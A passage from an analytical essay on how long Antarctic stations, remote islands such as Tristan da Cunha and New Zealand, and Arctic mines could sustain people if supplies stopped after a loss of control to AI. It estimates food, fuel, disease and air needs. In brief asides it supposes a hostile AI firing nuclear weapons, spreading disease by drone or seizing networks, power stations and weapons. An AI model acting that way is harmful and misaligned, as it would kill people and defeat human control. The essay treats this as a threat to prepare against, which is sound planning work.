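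Leaving the continent would be much harder. Palmer has small inflatable boats, but Cape Horn is almost 1,000 km away across some of the roughest water in the world. Ernest Shackleton and five companions sailed a 7-metre boat about 1,300 km from Elephant Island to South Georgia in 1916, but few research stations today have a navigator and seamen like theirs.

### Living on seals and penguins

The crew of a coastal station could hunt for food. In January 1912 a ship landed six men of Robert Scott's expedition, known as the Northern Party, on the coast of Victoria Land with food for several weeks of sledging. Sea ice stopped the ship from collecting them. They dug a cave in a snowdrift and spent the winter there, living largely on seals and penguins and burning blubber for light and cooking. They were filthy, hungry and often ill with diarrhoea, but all six survived and walked back to the expedition's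 base in the spring.

A 400 kg Weddell seal might yield 100 kg of blubber and 120 kg of meat, containing about 900,000 kcal in total. That would feed 20 people for 15 days at 3,000 kcal each per day, so they would need about 25 seals a year, or considerably more if they burned some of the blubber or couldn't tolerate a diet that was mostly fat. Fresh meat also contains enough vitamin C to prevent scurvy if it isn't overcooked.

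Hunting the seals and penguins that live near Palmer would greatly extend the station's endurance if food was the first supply to run out. Antarctic Treaty rules protect these animals in normal times. The crew would have to learn butchery quickly and build up a stock in summer, because many animals leave when the sea freezes. There is nothing to hunt at the South Pole, which is more than 1,000 km from the coast.

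### What a greenhouse can add

The best-documented Antarctic greenhouse is EDEN ISS, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set up in a container near Germany's Neumayer III station to test growing methods for space. It had 12.5 m² of growing area under artificial light. In nine and a half months of 2018 it produced 268 kg of food, including 117 kg of lettuce, 67 kg of cucumbers and 50 kg of tomatoes. DLR put its average power use at 0.8 kilowatts per square metre, or 10 kilowatts in total.

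The harvest was good, but it was mostly water. Lettuce and cucumbers have about 150 kcal per kilogram and tomatoes about 180, so the whole crop contained around 45,000 kcal. At 3,000 kcal a day, it would have fed one person for 15 days, or the station's ten winterers for a day and a half, and it covered about 0.5% of their calorie needs. At Palmer's fuel efficiency, generating the electricity used to grow it would take about 4,600 gallons of diesel, or about 300 gallons to feed one person for a day.

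Other stations have had similar results. *Food Service and Food System Logistics at the South Pole* (2003) describes the output of the station's hydroponic garden as trace amounts of herbs and salad. The garden's lamps used so much power that they needed water cooling, but staff had replaced half of them with LEDs by 2014, according to *2020...hindsight and the future*. In 2023 Russian scientists at Vostok grew eight ripe watermelons, none much over a kilogram, which together contained less food energy than one person needs in a day.

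Potatoes and wheat would be more useful than salad. Research for space missions suggests that 40 to 50 m² of such crops under bright light could feed one person. At EDEN ISS's power use, 45 m² per person would take 36 kilowatts. Feeding 45 people would therefore take about 1,600 kilowatts, which exceeds the full output of two of the South Pole's main generators. A greenhouse may be worth running for vitamins and morale, but a crew short of fuel would be wise to turn it off.

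### Wind and sunlight instead of diesel

Renewable energy could extend endurance much further. Babinec, Baring-Gould and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of renewable energy for power generation at the South Pole*, modelled a combination of solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and diesel generators for a steady load of 170 kilowatts. The cheapest combination used 95% less diesel than generators alone. At 12 kilowatt-hours per gallon, that would cut annual fuel use from 124,000 gallons to about 6,200. The station's full tanks would then last for decades, so the limit would be food or a broken machine instead of fuel.

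Nobody has built this system, and its performance in winter is the least certain part. The sun stays below the horizon for six months, so the turbines would have to supply most of the power. The turbine model that Babinec and colleagues chose normally shuts down below −40°C, while the yearly average at the Pole is about −50°C. They assumed that a modified version could run down to −70°C, which initial assessments suggest is possible. Waste heat from diesel generators also warms the station, so a crew relying on wind would need extra electricity for heating.

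Coastal stations have more experience with wind power. The Antarctic Sun reported that three turbines on Ross Island saved about 78,000 gallons of fuel in a year. At Mawson, two turbines once supplied 65% of the electricity, but one collapsed in 2017 and the operator shut down the other as a precaution. A crew without a crane or replacement parts could lose most of its power the same way. Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station runs entirely on wind and sun, but people live there only in summer.

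### Vostok without its power plant

In April 1982, as winter was setting in, a fire at the Soviet station Vostok killed one man and destroyed the power plant. Vostok is more than 1,000 km from the coast, and in July 1983 it recorded −89.2°C, still the lowest air temperature measured at any weather station. No aircraft could reach the remaining 20 men until summer. They got an old generator working, made diesel stoves from metal cylinders, and crowded into a single building. All 20 survived the wait of about eight months.

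The men at Vostok managed with far less, which suggests that the estimate for the Lifeboat isn't too optimistic. But they still had their fuel and mechanics who could improvise. The fire had destroyed the machines that used the fuel, and if it had spread to the tanks, it could have killed everyone. The men also knew that relief would come in summer.

Modern stations try to keep their backup generators away from the main ones. At the South Pole, the backups are in a different building, and several emergency fuel tanks are placed around the site. But diesel can freeze in tanks on the surface. In 1960–61 the winter crew had to haul frozen diesel to a heated garage to thaw it.

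### Infections that arrived with the summer crew

Stations kept receiving ships and aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the virus arrived with them. In December 2020, 36 people tested positive at Chile's O'Higgins base after a supply ship visited. A year later, about two-thirds of the 25 people at Princess Elisabeth station caught the virus despite vaccinations, tests and a quarantine in South Africa. At McMurdo, about a tenth of the population tested positive in the spring of 2022, and the National Science Foundation paused most travel to the continent for two weeks.

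All three outbreaks followed new arrivals, which fits the idea that a station cut off in midwinter would miss the start of a pandemic. But long isolation may not fully protect a crew. In 1969, six of the 12 men at a British base on Adelaide Island came down with colds after 17 weeks without outside contact. Investigators never found the source, but a virus may have survived in someone's body or belongings. A more dangerous disease could also break out months after a crew's last visitor left.

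### Trouble within the crew

Turchin and Green expected people selected for long expeditions to be better organised and better educated than others, and so better prepared for survival. Selection doesn't always prevent serious conflict, though. In early 2025 a member of the nine-person team at South Africa's SANAE IV station emailed the authorities, accusing a colleague of assault and threats and asking for rescue. The South African government confirmed an assault had followed a dispute over a change of work schedule. It left the team in place, with psychologists in regular remote contact, and said the man had apologised. In 2018 a man at Russia's Bellingshausen station stabbed a colleague, who was flown to Chile for treatment.

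Harassment is a more common problem. In a 2022 report for the National Science Foundation, 59% of the women surveyed said they had experienced sexual harassment or assault in the American programme. Women are usually a minority of the winter crew, and a victim can't leave until flights resume.

Serious mental illness seems to be less frequent. A study of Americans who wintered between 1994 and 1997 found that about 5% met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, which would be about two people in a crew of 45. Many more have trouble sleeping, become irritable or withdraw from the group, usually without lasting harm.

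These crews had passed medical and psychological checks, could talk to their families, and knew roughly when they would go home. After a loss of control, the same people would have no psychologist to call and no return date, and they would have to agree on how to share food for three years. Moving early into the smallest possible space would save the most fuel, but it would also confine people who were already quarrelling to the same few rooms.

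## How long remote islanders could live without ships

The winter crew of a polar station lives mostly on stores, but many islanders grow or catch much of what they eat. If they produce a share g of what they use, the stock only has to cover the rest:

T = S / (N × r × (1 − g))

Suppose an island's shop holds enough food to feed everyone for 90 days. If gardens and boats provide 80% of the diet, this food lasts 450 days. At 95% it lasts almost five years, and at 100% the islanders don't need it. How long they could live without ships would then depend on supplies they can't make, such as diesel or insulin.

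### What makes an island a good refuge

Turchin and Green thought only a few of the world's million or so islands would be suitable. Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, away from shipping routes and without an airport. It has 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, because a larger population would be harder to govern and quarantine, while an empty island would lack houses and equipment. It also has fertile soil, fresh water, wood and a source of energy such as wind or geothermal heat. A mountain at least 1 km high would protect people from giant tsunamis, and a sheltered harbour would let large ships in.

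Few islands meet all these criteria. Good harbours tend to attract ships and navies, and many of the remotest islands are nature reserves where farming is illegal. Turchin and Green marked 11 of the 15 islands in their comparison as able to sustain themselves, but some of these judgements look too generous. Japan, one of the 11, grows less than 40% of the calories its people eat. Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, is on the list partly for its coal, but the power station in its main town switched to diesel in 2023 and Norway closed its last mine there in 2025. Turchin and Green wrote that Easter Island had supported several thousand people for over a thousand years. Archaeologists now usually date its first settlement to around 1200, about 500 years before European ships arrived, and today's residents import most of their food.

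The comparison omits Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic that meets more of the criteria than most of the 15. It has farmland, a 2,000-metre mountain and no airport. However, the mountain is a volcano, and its eruption in 1961 forced everyone to leave for two years.

| Kind of island | Example | People | Deliveries | What it imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small farming community | Tristan da Cunha | A little over 200 | About ten ships a year | Fuel, medicines, parts, some food |
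| Small farming community | Pitcairn | About 40 | A supply ship every few months | Fuel, medicines, parts, some food |
| Uncontacted people | North Sentinel | Unknown, probably 50 to 200 | None | Nothing |
| Staffed outpost | Kerguelen | 45 in winter, up to 120 in summer | About four ships a year | Almost everything |
| Island state | Iceland | About 390,000 | Constant | Oil, medicines, machinery, grain |
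| Island state | New Zealand | About 5.3 million | Constant | Oil, medicines, machinery |

### Kerguelen after the sheep

Turchin and Green considered Kerguelen one of the best islands for long-term survival, partly because it had 3,000 sheep, but the last of these had disappeared by 2016, two years before their paper came out. Station staff had bred the sheep for meat since the 1950s on Île Longue, a small island near the base. Conservation managers have been removing the archipelago's introduced grazing animals, which Cooper, in *Kerguelen’s alien herbivorous mammals are on the way out*, calls good news for burrowing petrels. Reindeer remain for now, and in July 2026 the French biodiversity agency (OFB) announced a project to continue and improve the control of their numbers.

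The 45 winter staff would need about 49 million kcal a year. If a reindeer yields 75,000 kcal, they would have to kill more than 650 a year, which only a herd of several thousand could sustain. Seals would be a better source of food, because about 55 a year the size of a Weddell seal would be enough. Kerguelen has one of the world's largest populations of elephant seals, which are often much heavier. The edible Kerguelen cabbage would supply vitamin C. But migrating birds can bring disease to even the remotest island, as Turchin and Green foresaw. A dangerous strain of bird flu reached Kerguelen in late 2024 and killed elephant seals as well as birds.

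Diesel would be harder to replace. Winters on Kerguelen are far milder than in Antarctica, with temperatures near freezing, but the islands have no large trees to burn. The staff also couldn't build a ship, so Turchin and Green warn that people might be trapped there forever.

French colonists tried to settle Kerguelen permanently by farming sheep at Port-Couvreux, on the main island, as others had done in the Falklands. They abandoned the settlement in 1931, leaving some buildings and a small graveyard.

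Turchin and Green name Auckland Island, south of New Zealand, as similar to Kerguelen, and two shipwrecks there in 1864 show how much the outcome on such an island can vary. In January the schooner Grafton ran aground with five men, who took tools, timber and canvas from the wreck, built a hut and lived mainly on sea lions. All five survived for about a year and a half, until three of them sailed a rebuilt dinghy to New Zealand and sent help for the others. In May the Invercauld sank at the other end of the island. Nineteen of its crew got ashore with almost no equipment, and only three were alive when a ship found them a year later. The Grafton's crew worked together better, but they also had a wreck to salvage. The staff at Kerguelen would be more like the Grafton's crew, because they would have a whole station's tools and building materials.

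### A month, a year and a decade on Tristan da Cunha

Tristan is about 2,800 km from Cape Town, and the voyage takes roughly a week. The islanders grow potatoes, keep cattle and sheep, and earn most of their income by exporting lobster.

In the first month, the lack of a ship would cause few shortages. Rough seas often stop ships from unloading, so the islanders are used to late deliveries. People who needed an operation that the island's small hospital couldn't perform would be in the most danger, because nobody could take them to Cape Town.

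Diesel would probably run short within the first year. If the tanks held six months' supply at normal use, cutting consumption to a third would make it last 18 months. When it ran out, the islanders would lose their freezers, tractors and motor boats. They lost their electricity once before, in 2008, when a fire destroyed the fish factory and the generators that supplied the island. Running out of medicines would be more serious. Many tablets still work well past their expiry date, but insulin needs a refrigerator and gradually loses its strength. An unusually large share of Tristan's people have asthma, and some of them might die once the inhalers were empty.

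The islanders would probably not starve. At an average of 2,200 kcal a day each, 220 people need 177 million kcal a year. About 115 tonnes of potatoes would provide half of this. A hand-worked field might yield 15 tonnes per hectare, but the islanders would have to keep 2.5 tonnes of that as seed and might lose 15% of the rest to rot. They would therefore need to plant about 11 hectares and get the other half of their calories from fish, meat, milk and eggs. They could do this without tractors, but it would take much more of everyone's time.

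| Time without ships | What runs out or fails | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Hospital care abroad, fresh fruit | None for serious illness |
| First year | Flour, sugar, cooking gas, many medicines, perhaps diesel | Potatoes, fish, firewood, oxen |
| First decade | Engines, batteries, nets, rope, glasses, metal tools | Wool and hides for clothing, repaired tools, rowing boats |

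The islanders' ancestors went through something similar. In 1906 many of the cattle on Tristan died and the potato crop almost failed, but most families refused an offer to leave. By some accounts, no ship called from 1909 until 1919, when a British cruiser brought news that the First World War was over. About a hundred people had lived through that decade without outside help.

Their success is good evidence that an island of this kind can support people for ten years. But they knew how to spin wool, sew canvas boats and plough with oxen, and nobody on the island depended on modern medicine. Some of today's older residents learned these skills as children, so a catastrophe in 2026 would be easier for the islanders than the same one in 2056.

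A small community can also lose many of its workers in a single accident. In 1885, 15 men from Tristan rowed out to meet a passing ship and never came back, leaving only a few grown men on the island. Without motors or weather forecasts, fishing would again become one of the islanders' most dangerous tasks.

### The lost settlements of Pitcairn and Henderson

Turchin and Green note that Pitcairn has sustained a small population for 200 years and that an earlier population died out. When the mutineers from HMS Bounty arrived in 1790, they found stone carvings and old temple platforms, but no people.

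Polynesians had settled Pitcairn and neighbouring Henderson Island several centuries earlier. The two islands are about 200 km apart, and Mangareva, which was much larger and more populous, is some 500 km from Pitcairn. Pitcairn had volcanic glass and fine-grained rock for making blades, but little shallow reef for fishing. Henderson, a raised coral island, had plenty of seabirds and turtles but hardly any fresh water and no stone hard enough for good tools. Mangareva could supply oyster shell for fish hooks. Excavations by the archaeologist Marshall Weisler in the early 1990s found imported stone and shell in Henderson's older layers. The imports stopped around 1450, and the people of Henderson then made their blades from giant clam shells.

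Henderson's inhabitants seem to have survived like this for several generations. A Spanish expedition found the island empty in 1606, and nobody knows whether the last inhabitants died there or left by canoe. A common explanation for the end of the voyages is that the Mangarevans cut down their large trees and fought each other over the remaining food, so they could no longer build or crew big canoes.

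Food and fresh water on the two smaller islands had been just as limited while the settlements were doing well. What had changed was the loss of their trading partner, which had supplied tools and perhaps husbands and wives (the later section on founding a population covers inbreeding). An island that looks self-sufficient may therefore depend on a neighbour, and the effects of losing that neighbour may take a century to appear. Likewise, a group that seemed to be doing well ten years after a loss of control could still be slowly failing.

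The mutineers' own colony nearly destroyed itself much sooner. Fifteen men settled on Pitcairn in 1790, nine from the Bounty and six from Polynesia, along with twelve women. By the end of 1800 only one of the men was alive, and most of the others had killed one another in quarrels over women and land. The women and children kept the settlement going. The whole population later left twice, for Tahiti in 1831 and Norfolk Island in 1856, both times because Pitcairn seemed too small for them. Some families returned. They could make these journeys only because other people sent ships.

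Emigration can end a settlement too. In 1930 the last 36 people on St Kilda, off the west coast of Scotland, asked the government to evacuate them because so many young people had left that the rest could no longer do all the work. After a loss of control, nobody could evacuate islanders in the same position, so they would have to manage with too few workers.

### Peoples who need no ships

The people of North Sentinel, in the Indian Ocean, live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they attack outsiders who land. Turchin and Green think the islanders might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared. They apparently survived the 2004 tsunami without help. They use some iron from shipwrecks but lived there long before they had it.

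Most other uncontacted peoples live in forests, mainly in the Amazon. In 2025 Survival International, which campaigns for indigenous peoples, counted 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, while Beckstead had used a figure of more than 100. It also warned that loggers, miners and others entering their land could wipe out half of these groups within a decade. A catastrophe that stopped the logging might improve their chances, unless an AI started using the same land.

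These peoples are the best prepared for an indifferent or failed adversary, because they would lose nothing if trade ended. Their main weakness is disease. In 1880 a British officer took six people from North Sentinel to Port Blair, where the two adults soon fell ill and died. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand before the British settled there and number about fifty today. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel, but after a collapse nobody would enforce the ban, and a single boat of refugees could bring measles or influenza.

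If these peoples survived, humanity would not go extinct, but their descendants would probably take thousands of years to rebuild an industrial civilisation, if they wanted one at all. Outsiders can't speed this up by giving them books or tools in advance, because contact could kill them.

People with only some traditional skills fall in between. Turchin and Green point out that northern hunters who come to depend on rifles and motor boats and forget the older methods are less likely to survive a collapse. A village that has lived in a remote place for centuries can lose the ability to survive without outside supplies within two generations.

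### Food and fuel in New Zealand and Iceland

Tristan and Kerguelen could keep people alive but couldn't maintain a hospital, a steelworks or a university. New Zealand might be able to, and Turchin and Green think it could sustain roughly mid-20th-century technology on its own.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, asked in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (2022) which island nations could feed themselves and keep a complex society going if soot or volcanic gas suddenly dimmed the sun. An AI that fired the world's nuclear weapons could cause a nuclear winter, so the results matter for some losses of control.

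They took published estimates of how much food energy 38 island nations produce per person, then subtracted the losses that a climate and crop model predicted for three sizes of nuclear war. They kept the nations that would still have at least 2,200 kcal per person per day, enough for people to avoid losing weight. New Zealand normally produces 9,569 kcal, so a loss of 58% leaves about 4,000. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five nations passed. The preprint, whose figures changed slightly on publication, gives these results:

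| Island nation | Food produced in a normal year (kcal per person per day) | Food produced in the worst nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 |

According to their summary of the study, Boyd and Wilson then compared eight nations on 13 factors that might help a society stay intact, including energy, manufacturing, political stability, education and military spending. Australia had the best average rank, 2.1, followed by New Zealand with 2.5 and Iceland with 2.8.

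They were much less confident about New Zealand after examining it closely, despite its high rank. It has plenty of food, but it imports all its refined fuel and many of the parts its machines need. They think that without trade it could fall back to something like 18th-century farming. They explicitly disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through with most of its technology intact. According to the University of Otago, Wilson considers the country less resilient than it was in the 1980s, because it now depends more on imported diesel and digital infrastructure.

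Diesel is the clearest example. The government has published diesel stocks every week since war in the Middle East disrupted the oil market in 2026. *Fuel stock and shipping updates* (2026), from MBIE, the ministry responsible for energy, gives 25.7 days of diesel in the country on 8 November 2026, or 275 million litres at 10.7 million litres a day. Another 26.7 days' worth was on ships, which might never arrive after a catastrophe. Radio New Zealand's *‘Very unlikely’ government will go ahead with 12-cent fuel tax rise* (2026) reported only 17.5 days in the country in April, so how long the diesel lasted could depend heavily on when the ships stopped coming.

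The government also controls the release of 87.5 million litres of diesel at Marsden Point, the site of a former refinery. In *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026), the New Zealand Government announced that this reserve would stay in place until August 2027. Including this reserve, New Zealand had about 362 million litres of diesel in November, or 34 days of normal use.

Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, calculated how much diesel the country would need just to feed itself. They worked out how many hectares of wheat, potatoes or dairy pasture could feed 5.1 million people, multiplied this by the diesel each hectare takes, and added the fuel for trucks to carry the harvest 20 km. Applying their figures to the November stock gives these results:

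| What New Zealand uses diesel for | Diesel needed per year | How long 362 million litres would last |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as usual | 3,900 million litres | 34 days |
| Everything, with a 90% cut | 390 million litres | 339 days |
| Farm machinery, as in 2019 | 295 million litres | 1.2 years |
| Feeding everyone on milk | 39 million litres | 9 years |
| Feeding everyone on potatoes | 12 million litres | 29 years |
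| Feeding everyone on wheat | 5.4 million litres | 67 years |

The last three rows assume that the fuel would keep, but diesel usually lasts only six months to two years in storage, so it would spoil long before farmers had burned it all. The wheat figure leaves out the fuel needed to bake and distribute bread. Farmers would also have to grow almost three times as much wheat as they do now. Hospitals, water pumps and power-line repairs would need fuel too.

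In a severe shortage, hospitals, schools, courts, money services and essential utilities would get fuel first, according to the New Zealand Government's *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan* (2026). Food producers would come next and would have to use less. This is sensible if imports resume after some months. If imports stopped for good, the country would have to decide quickly how much fuel to divert from other uses so that farmers could plant the next crop and start making their own fuel.

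New Zealand could replace the diesel with fuel made from canola oil. Boyd and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 hectares of canola would sustain wheat production in a normal climate, compared with 710 hectares planted in 2020. In the worst nuclear winter, with longer truck journeys, it would take about 35,000 hectares. One factory already presses roughly 14 million litres of canola oil a year for food, more than wheat production would need in a normal climate. But the country would have to build the equipment to turn the oil into fuel, and the first harvest could be most of a year away.

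Iceland would have less trouble with electricity, which comes almost entirely from rivers and volcanic heat. Hot water from the ground also heats most of its homes, so these would stay warm without imported fuel. However, Iceland imports all its oil, which its fishing fleet needs. Fish would be a large part of the diet in an emergency, though a nuclear winter would probably reduce the catch. Boyd and colleagues mention an Icelandic government investigation which found that the country could grow canola to fuel its ships.

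In both countries a power station could fail because it lacked one imported part. Engineers could take parts from stations the country no longer needed, and closed factories would leave plenty of spare machinery. This might give them years or even decades to learn to make simpler replacements, which is longer than a submarine crew or the staff of a polar station would have.

### Keeping disease out

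An island can keep out a disease that travels with people if it closes in time. In November 1918 a steamer from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. In American Samoa, some 130 km away, the governor quarantined ships and had islanders patrol the coast for boats from the west. Turchin and Green note that no one there died of the disease. The difference was partly luck, because the governor had heard about the epidemic by radio before an infected ship arrived.

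COVID-19 provides evidence from many more islands. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that excess deaths were 64.8 per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. It also reports that more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively, so being surrounded by water was probably not the only reason for the lower death rate. *Small islands and pandemic influenza*, a modelling study from before COVID-19, concluded that few island nations could keep influenza out just by reducing travel, and that most would also need quarantine and screening.

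In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), Boyd and Wilson also ranked islands as refuges from a much worse pandemic, combining 14 national indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. Newswise reports that the study covered 20 island nations, that Japan and Cuba were also in the top five, and that the factors included education, military capability and health security. Boyd and Wilson also found that islands with fewer visitors and those farther from the nearest land tended to do better in the early months of COVID-19.

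An earlier version of the ranking, the NZ Herald reported, included only nations with more than 250,000 people because Boyd and Wilson assumed that larger populations were more likely to restart civilisation. This excluded Tristan and Pitcairn, which are easier to close off but could contribute far less to a recovery.

During COVID-19, closed islands still received fuel, medicine and spare parts from ships whose crews stayed aboard. In a much deadlier pandemic, those ships might stop coming. New Zealand would then be safe from the disease but would run short of diesel within weeks, and its government might be tempted to let in any tanker that appeared. An AI trying to infect the country could also send the disease by drone, which no border closure would stop.

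### A danger the rankings do not cover

Boyd and Wilson don't consider an adversary in either of their studies. Jehn and colleagues reviewed a wider range of dangers, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and concluded that no place on Earth is resilient to all of them, though Australia did best overall. They didn't assess hostile AI, although such an AI could start several of the catastrophes on their list.

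Some factors that raise an island's ranking in these studies could harm it after a loss of control. Boyd and Wilson measured communication by the share of people who use the internet, and Iceland came first with 99%. Hostile software could spread through that same connection. Ranking the least connected nation first would change the average ranks to roughly 2.3 for Australia, 2.9 for New Zealand and 3.4 for Iceland, but the order would stay the same because one factor among 13 has little effect on an average. Yet if an AI used the network to shut down power stations and fuel pumps, connectivity could matter more than the other 12 factors together. New Zealand, for example, might still have 34 days of diesel in its tanks but no quick way to distribute it.

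Cheap electricity would also help islanders, but it has already attracted data centres to Iceland, and an AI otherwise indifferent to people might want the power stations. Military spending improves Australia's rank and might help against pirates, but an AI could take over networked weapons. A large population would help recovery but give an adversary pursuing survivors more reason to attack.

These problems are smaller for the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, which would produce enough food even in the worst nuclear winter but have little industry. Many of their people already live in villages that grow most of their own food, and Jehn and colleagues think some could keep their traditional way of life after a global catastrophe. The two countries have more than a million people, spread over well over a hundred islands. If an AI ignored them, they might manage without ships better than New Zealand,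 although New Zealand would have far more of the knowledge and equipment needed to rebuild an industrial society.

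## How long a remote mine could support its workforce

Unlike a village in Vanuatu, which grows its own food but has few machines, a remote mine grows no food, though it has bulldozers, workshops and millions of litres of fuel. No published research seems to have estimated how long a working mine could support its people without deliveries, so any estimate is largely an inference from data about ordinary mining.

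The surface camp has beds, a kitchen and heating, and could support people for as long as its supplies lasted. The underground workings give better protection, but people could stay there only while certain machines kept running.

### Three diamond mines and an ice road

Three diamond mines in Canada's Northwest Territories have long depended on the Tibbitt to Contwoyto Winter Road, which runs for about 400 km, mostly over frozen lakes. Trucks can use it only in February and March, and everything arrives by air for the rest of the year.

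Two of the mines closed in 2026. Diavik produced its last diamonds in March (Rio Tinto, 2026), and Ekati stopped in July after its owner ran out of money. About 360 people had worked at Ekati, according to Global News' *Jobs hang in the balance as Ekati diamond mine in N.W.T. closing*, and an earlier plan could have kept it open until 2040. The third, Gahcho Kué, still operates. It employed about 850 people in late 2025, and its operator, De Beers, expects to close it in 2028 (Williams, *De Beers to take full ownership of NWT's Gahcho Kué diamond mine*, 2026).

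A mine stays open only while its ore makes money, so it's a less dependable refuge than a polar station or an inhabited island. All three of these mines could be closed by 2030. Others would remain in the Canadian Arctic, including gold and iron mines in Nunavut that receive supplies by ship in summer.

Ekati is the most useful example because survivors would keep it roughly as it is now. Production has stopped, and a small crew looks after the site, which is 300 km from Yellowknife, the nearest city.

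### Fuel for years

Ekati's former owner, Burgundy Diamond Mines, said the mine relied heavily on diesel for power, heating, mining and transport. PwC, the accounting firm a court put in charge of the site, then modelled how much fuel the remaining work would use and decided that Ekati did not need the ice road in early 2027, according to PwC's *Arctic Canadian Diamond Company Ltd., and Burgundy Diamonds (Canada) Limited* (2026). No other operator asked for the road either, so 2027 will probably be the first year without it since 1982, according to Niemuth's *N.W.T.’s ice road to 3 diamond mines unlikely to open for 2027* (2026).

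Williams (2026), in *As things stand, there’ll be no Tibbitt-Contwoyto winter road this year*, quotes a PwC letter saying that Ekati has enough fuel to last "through the 2027-2028 season". If that means until the end of March 2028, the stock in mid-September 2026 was enough for at least 564 days. PwC's plan includes clean-up work with heavy machinery, which survivors could stop. That would make the fuel last longer:

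| Fuel use compared with PwC's plan | Fuel lasts |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.5 years |
| Half | 3.1 years |
| A quarter | 6.2 years |

PwC has not published the number of litres, so it is unclear which row is the most realistic.

A working mine would start with much more fuel, at least in spring. The following estimate for such a mine makes five assumptions:

- The mine normally burns 40 million litres a year, a plausible amount for a large diamond mine.
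- The trucks leave it with exactly one year's supply at the end of March.
- After deliveries stop, the camp needs an average of 1.5 megawatts of electricity, which is within the range for McMurdo.
- Each litre of diesel produces 4 kilowatt-hours.
- Waste heat from the generators keeps the buildings warm.

The camp would then burn 9,000 litres a day, about a twelfth of what the working mine used.

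| When deliveries stop | Fuel left | Fuel lasts |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 40 million litres | 12 years |
| End of September | 20 million litres | 6 years |
| End of January | 6.7 million litres | 2 years |

If the camp also had to run boilers that doubled its fuel use, each of these times would halve. The longest times are doubtful anyway, because diesel deteriorates in storage, though more slowly in the cold.

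The second assumption may be too cautious. Gahcho Kué is still operating but apparently doesn't need the road in 2027, so it may have more than a year's fuel. Another explanation is that De Beers will stop mining sooner. Antena 3's *„Sfârșit de drum” pentru celebra șosea de gheață din Marele Nord Înghețat*, which retells a Financial Post story, gives 2027 as the closing date.

### Food for months

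Food would almost certainly run out first. Trucks can bring tins and flour once a year, but a camp with regular flights has little reason to store much fresh or frozen food. The mines do not publish how much food they hold. If 400 of a mine's 850 employees are on site, with the rest at home between shifts, a 60-day supply at 2 kg per person per day would be 48 tonnes. Half rations would stretch it to 120 days. At that point, even a mine cut off in January would still have more than a year and a half of fuel.

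A year's food for 400 people would weigh about 290 tonnes, or around ten truckloads. The ice road has carried thousands of loads in a single season and could easily deliver that much, so mines hold little food only because they don't need more.

Hunting couldn't make up the difference. *What the missing winter road could mean for Bathurst caribou* (Gohil, 2026) reports that the local caribou herd fell from about 470,000 animals in 1986 to 3,609 in 2025. At 75,000 kcal per animal, the entire herd would feed 400 people for about seven and a half months. Even 40 people living on caribou alone would need 584 a year, or 16% of the herd, which would soon destroy it. The lakes contain trout and whitefish, but fish grow slowly in such cold water.

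If 360 of the 400 people left at the start, the same 48 tonnes of food would last the other 40 for 600 days. A closed mine already has a small crew, but its managers would presumably order less food too.

The number of people on site would depend on how quickly the catastrophe developed. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, Ekati's owner suspended operations and left only a care and maintenance crew, according to IEMA (2021), which monitors the mine's environmental effects. A slow crisis might therefore leave a few dozen people with a large store of food, while a sudden one could strand hundreds.

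Unlike a polar crew, stranded workers could drive light vehicles to Yellowknife once the lakes had 30 or 40 cm of good ice, and they would have the machines to clear a track. Most would probably want to go, because their families live elsewhere. But other people could use the same route to reach the mine, and might bring a disease.

### Air, water and hoists underground

People might move underground to escape radioactive fallout or an attack, but this would not be possible at open-pit mines such as Gahcho Kué.

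People underground need fresh air first. A person breathes out about 0.55 m³ of carbon dioxide a day, and keeping the gas at 0.5% of the air takes about 110 m³ of fresh air a day. For 100 people, that is 11,000 m³ a day, roughly what a kitchen extractor hood can move. Mines have enormous fans mainly because of diesel engines, dust and blasting fumes. Ontario's rules require 0.06 m³ of air per second for each kilowatt of diesel power, so a single 250-kilowatt loader needs more than 100 times as much air as those 100 people.

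Survivors who left the engines off could therefore manage with a small fan, as long as air could enter by one route and leave by another. In some mines they would also have to clear methane or radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from rock. If the fan failed, the air already in the tunnels would last for

t = c × V / (0.55 × N)

where t is in days, V is the volume of the tunnels in cubic metres, N is the number of people and c is the highest share of carbon dioxide they can tolerate. With 100 people, 100,000 m³ of tunnels and a limit of 3%, t is about 55 days. At that level people would have headaches and be short of breath. The formula also assumes that the air mixes well and that no other gas builds up.

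Groundwater is the next problem. Suppose 20 litres a second flow into a mine 500 m deep. Lifting this water to the surface with pumps that are 70% efficient takes

1,000 × 9.81 × 0.02 × 500 / 0.7 ≈ 140,000 watts

If each litre of diesel yields 4 kilowatt-hours, the pumps would use 840 litres a day, about a tenth as much as the whole camp. The people could save this fuel by living in the upper tunnels and letting the lower ones flood. An empty space of 500,000 m³ below them would take about 290 days to fill. Arctic tunnels entirely within permafrost may stay dry without pumps, but people would need heating there.

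Some mines have a sloping tunnel that people can drive or walk up. Others have only vertical shafts, and workers ride in a cage on a cable. Lifting people takes little energy, but the hoist needs reliable electricity and regular inspection. In 2018 a storm cut the power to the Beatrix gold mine in South Africa and left 955 workers underground for more than a day. Mines with only vertical shafts have emergency ladders, but many people could not climb a kilometre.

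### Why deeper is not simply safer

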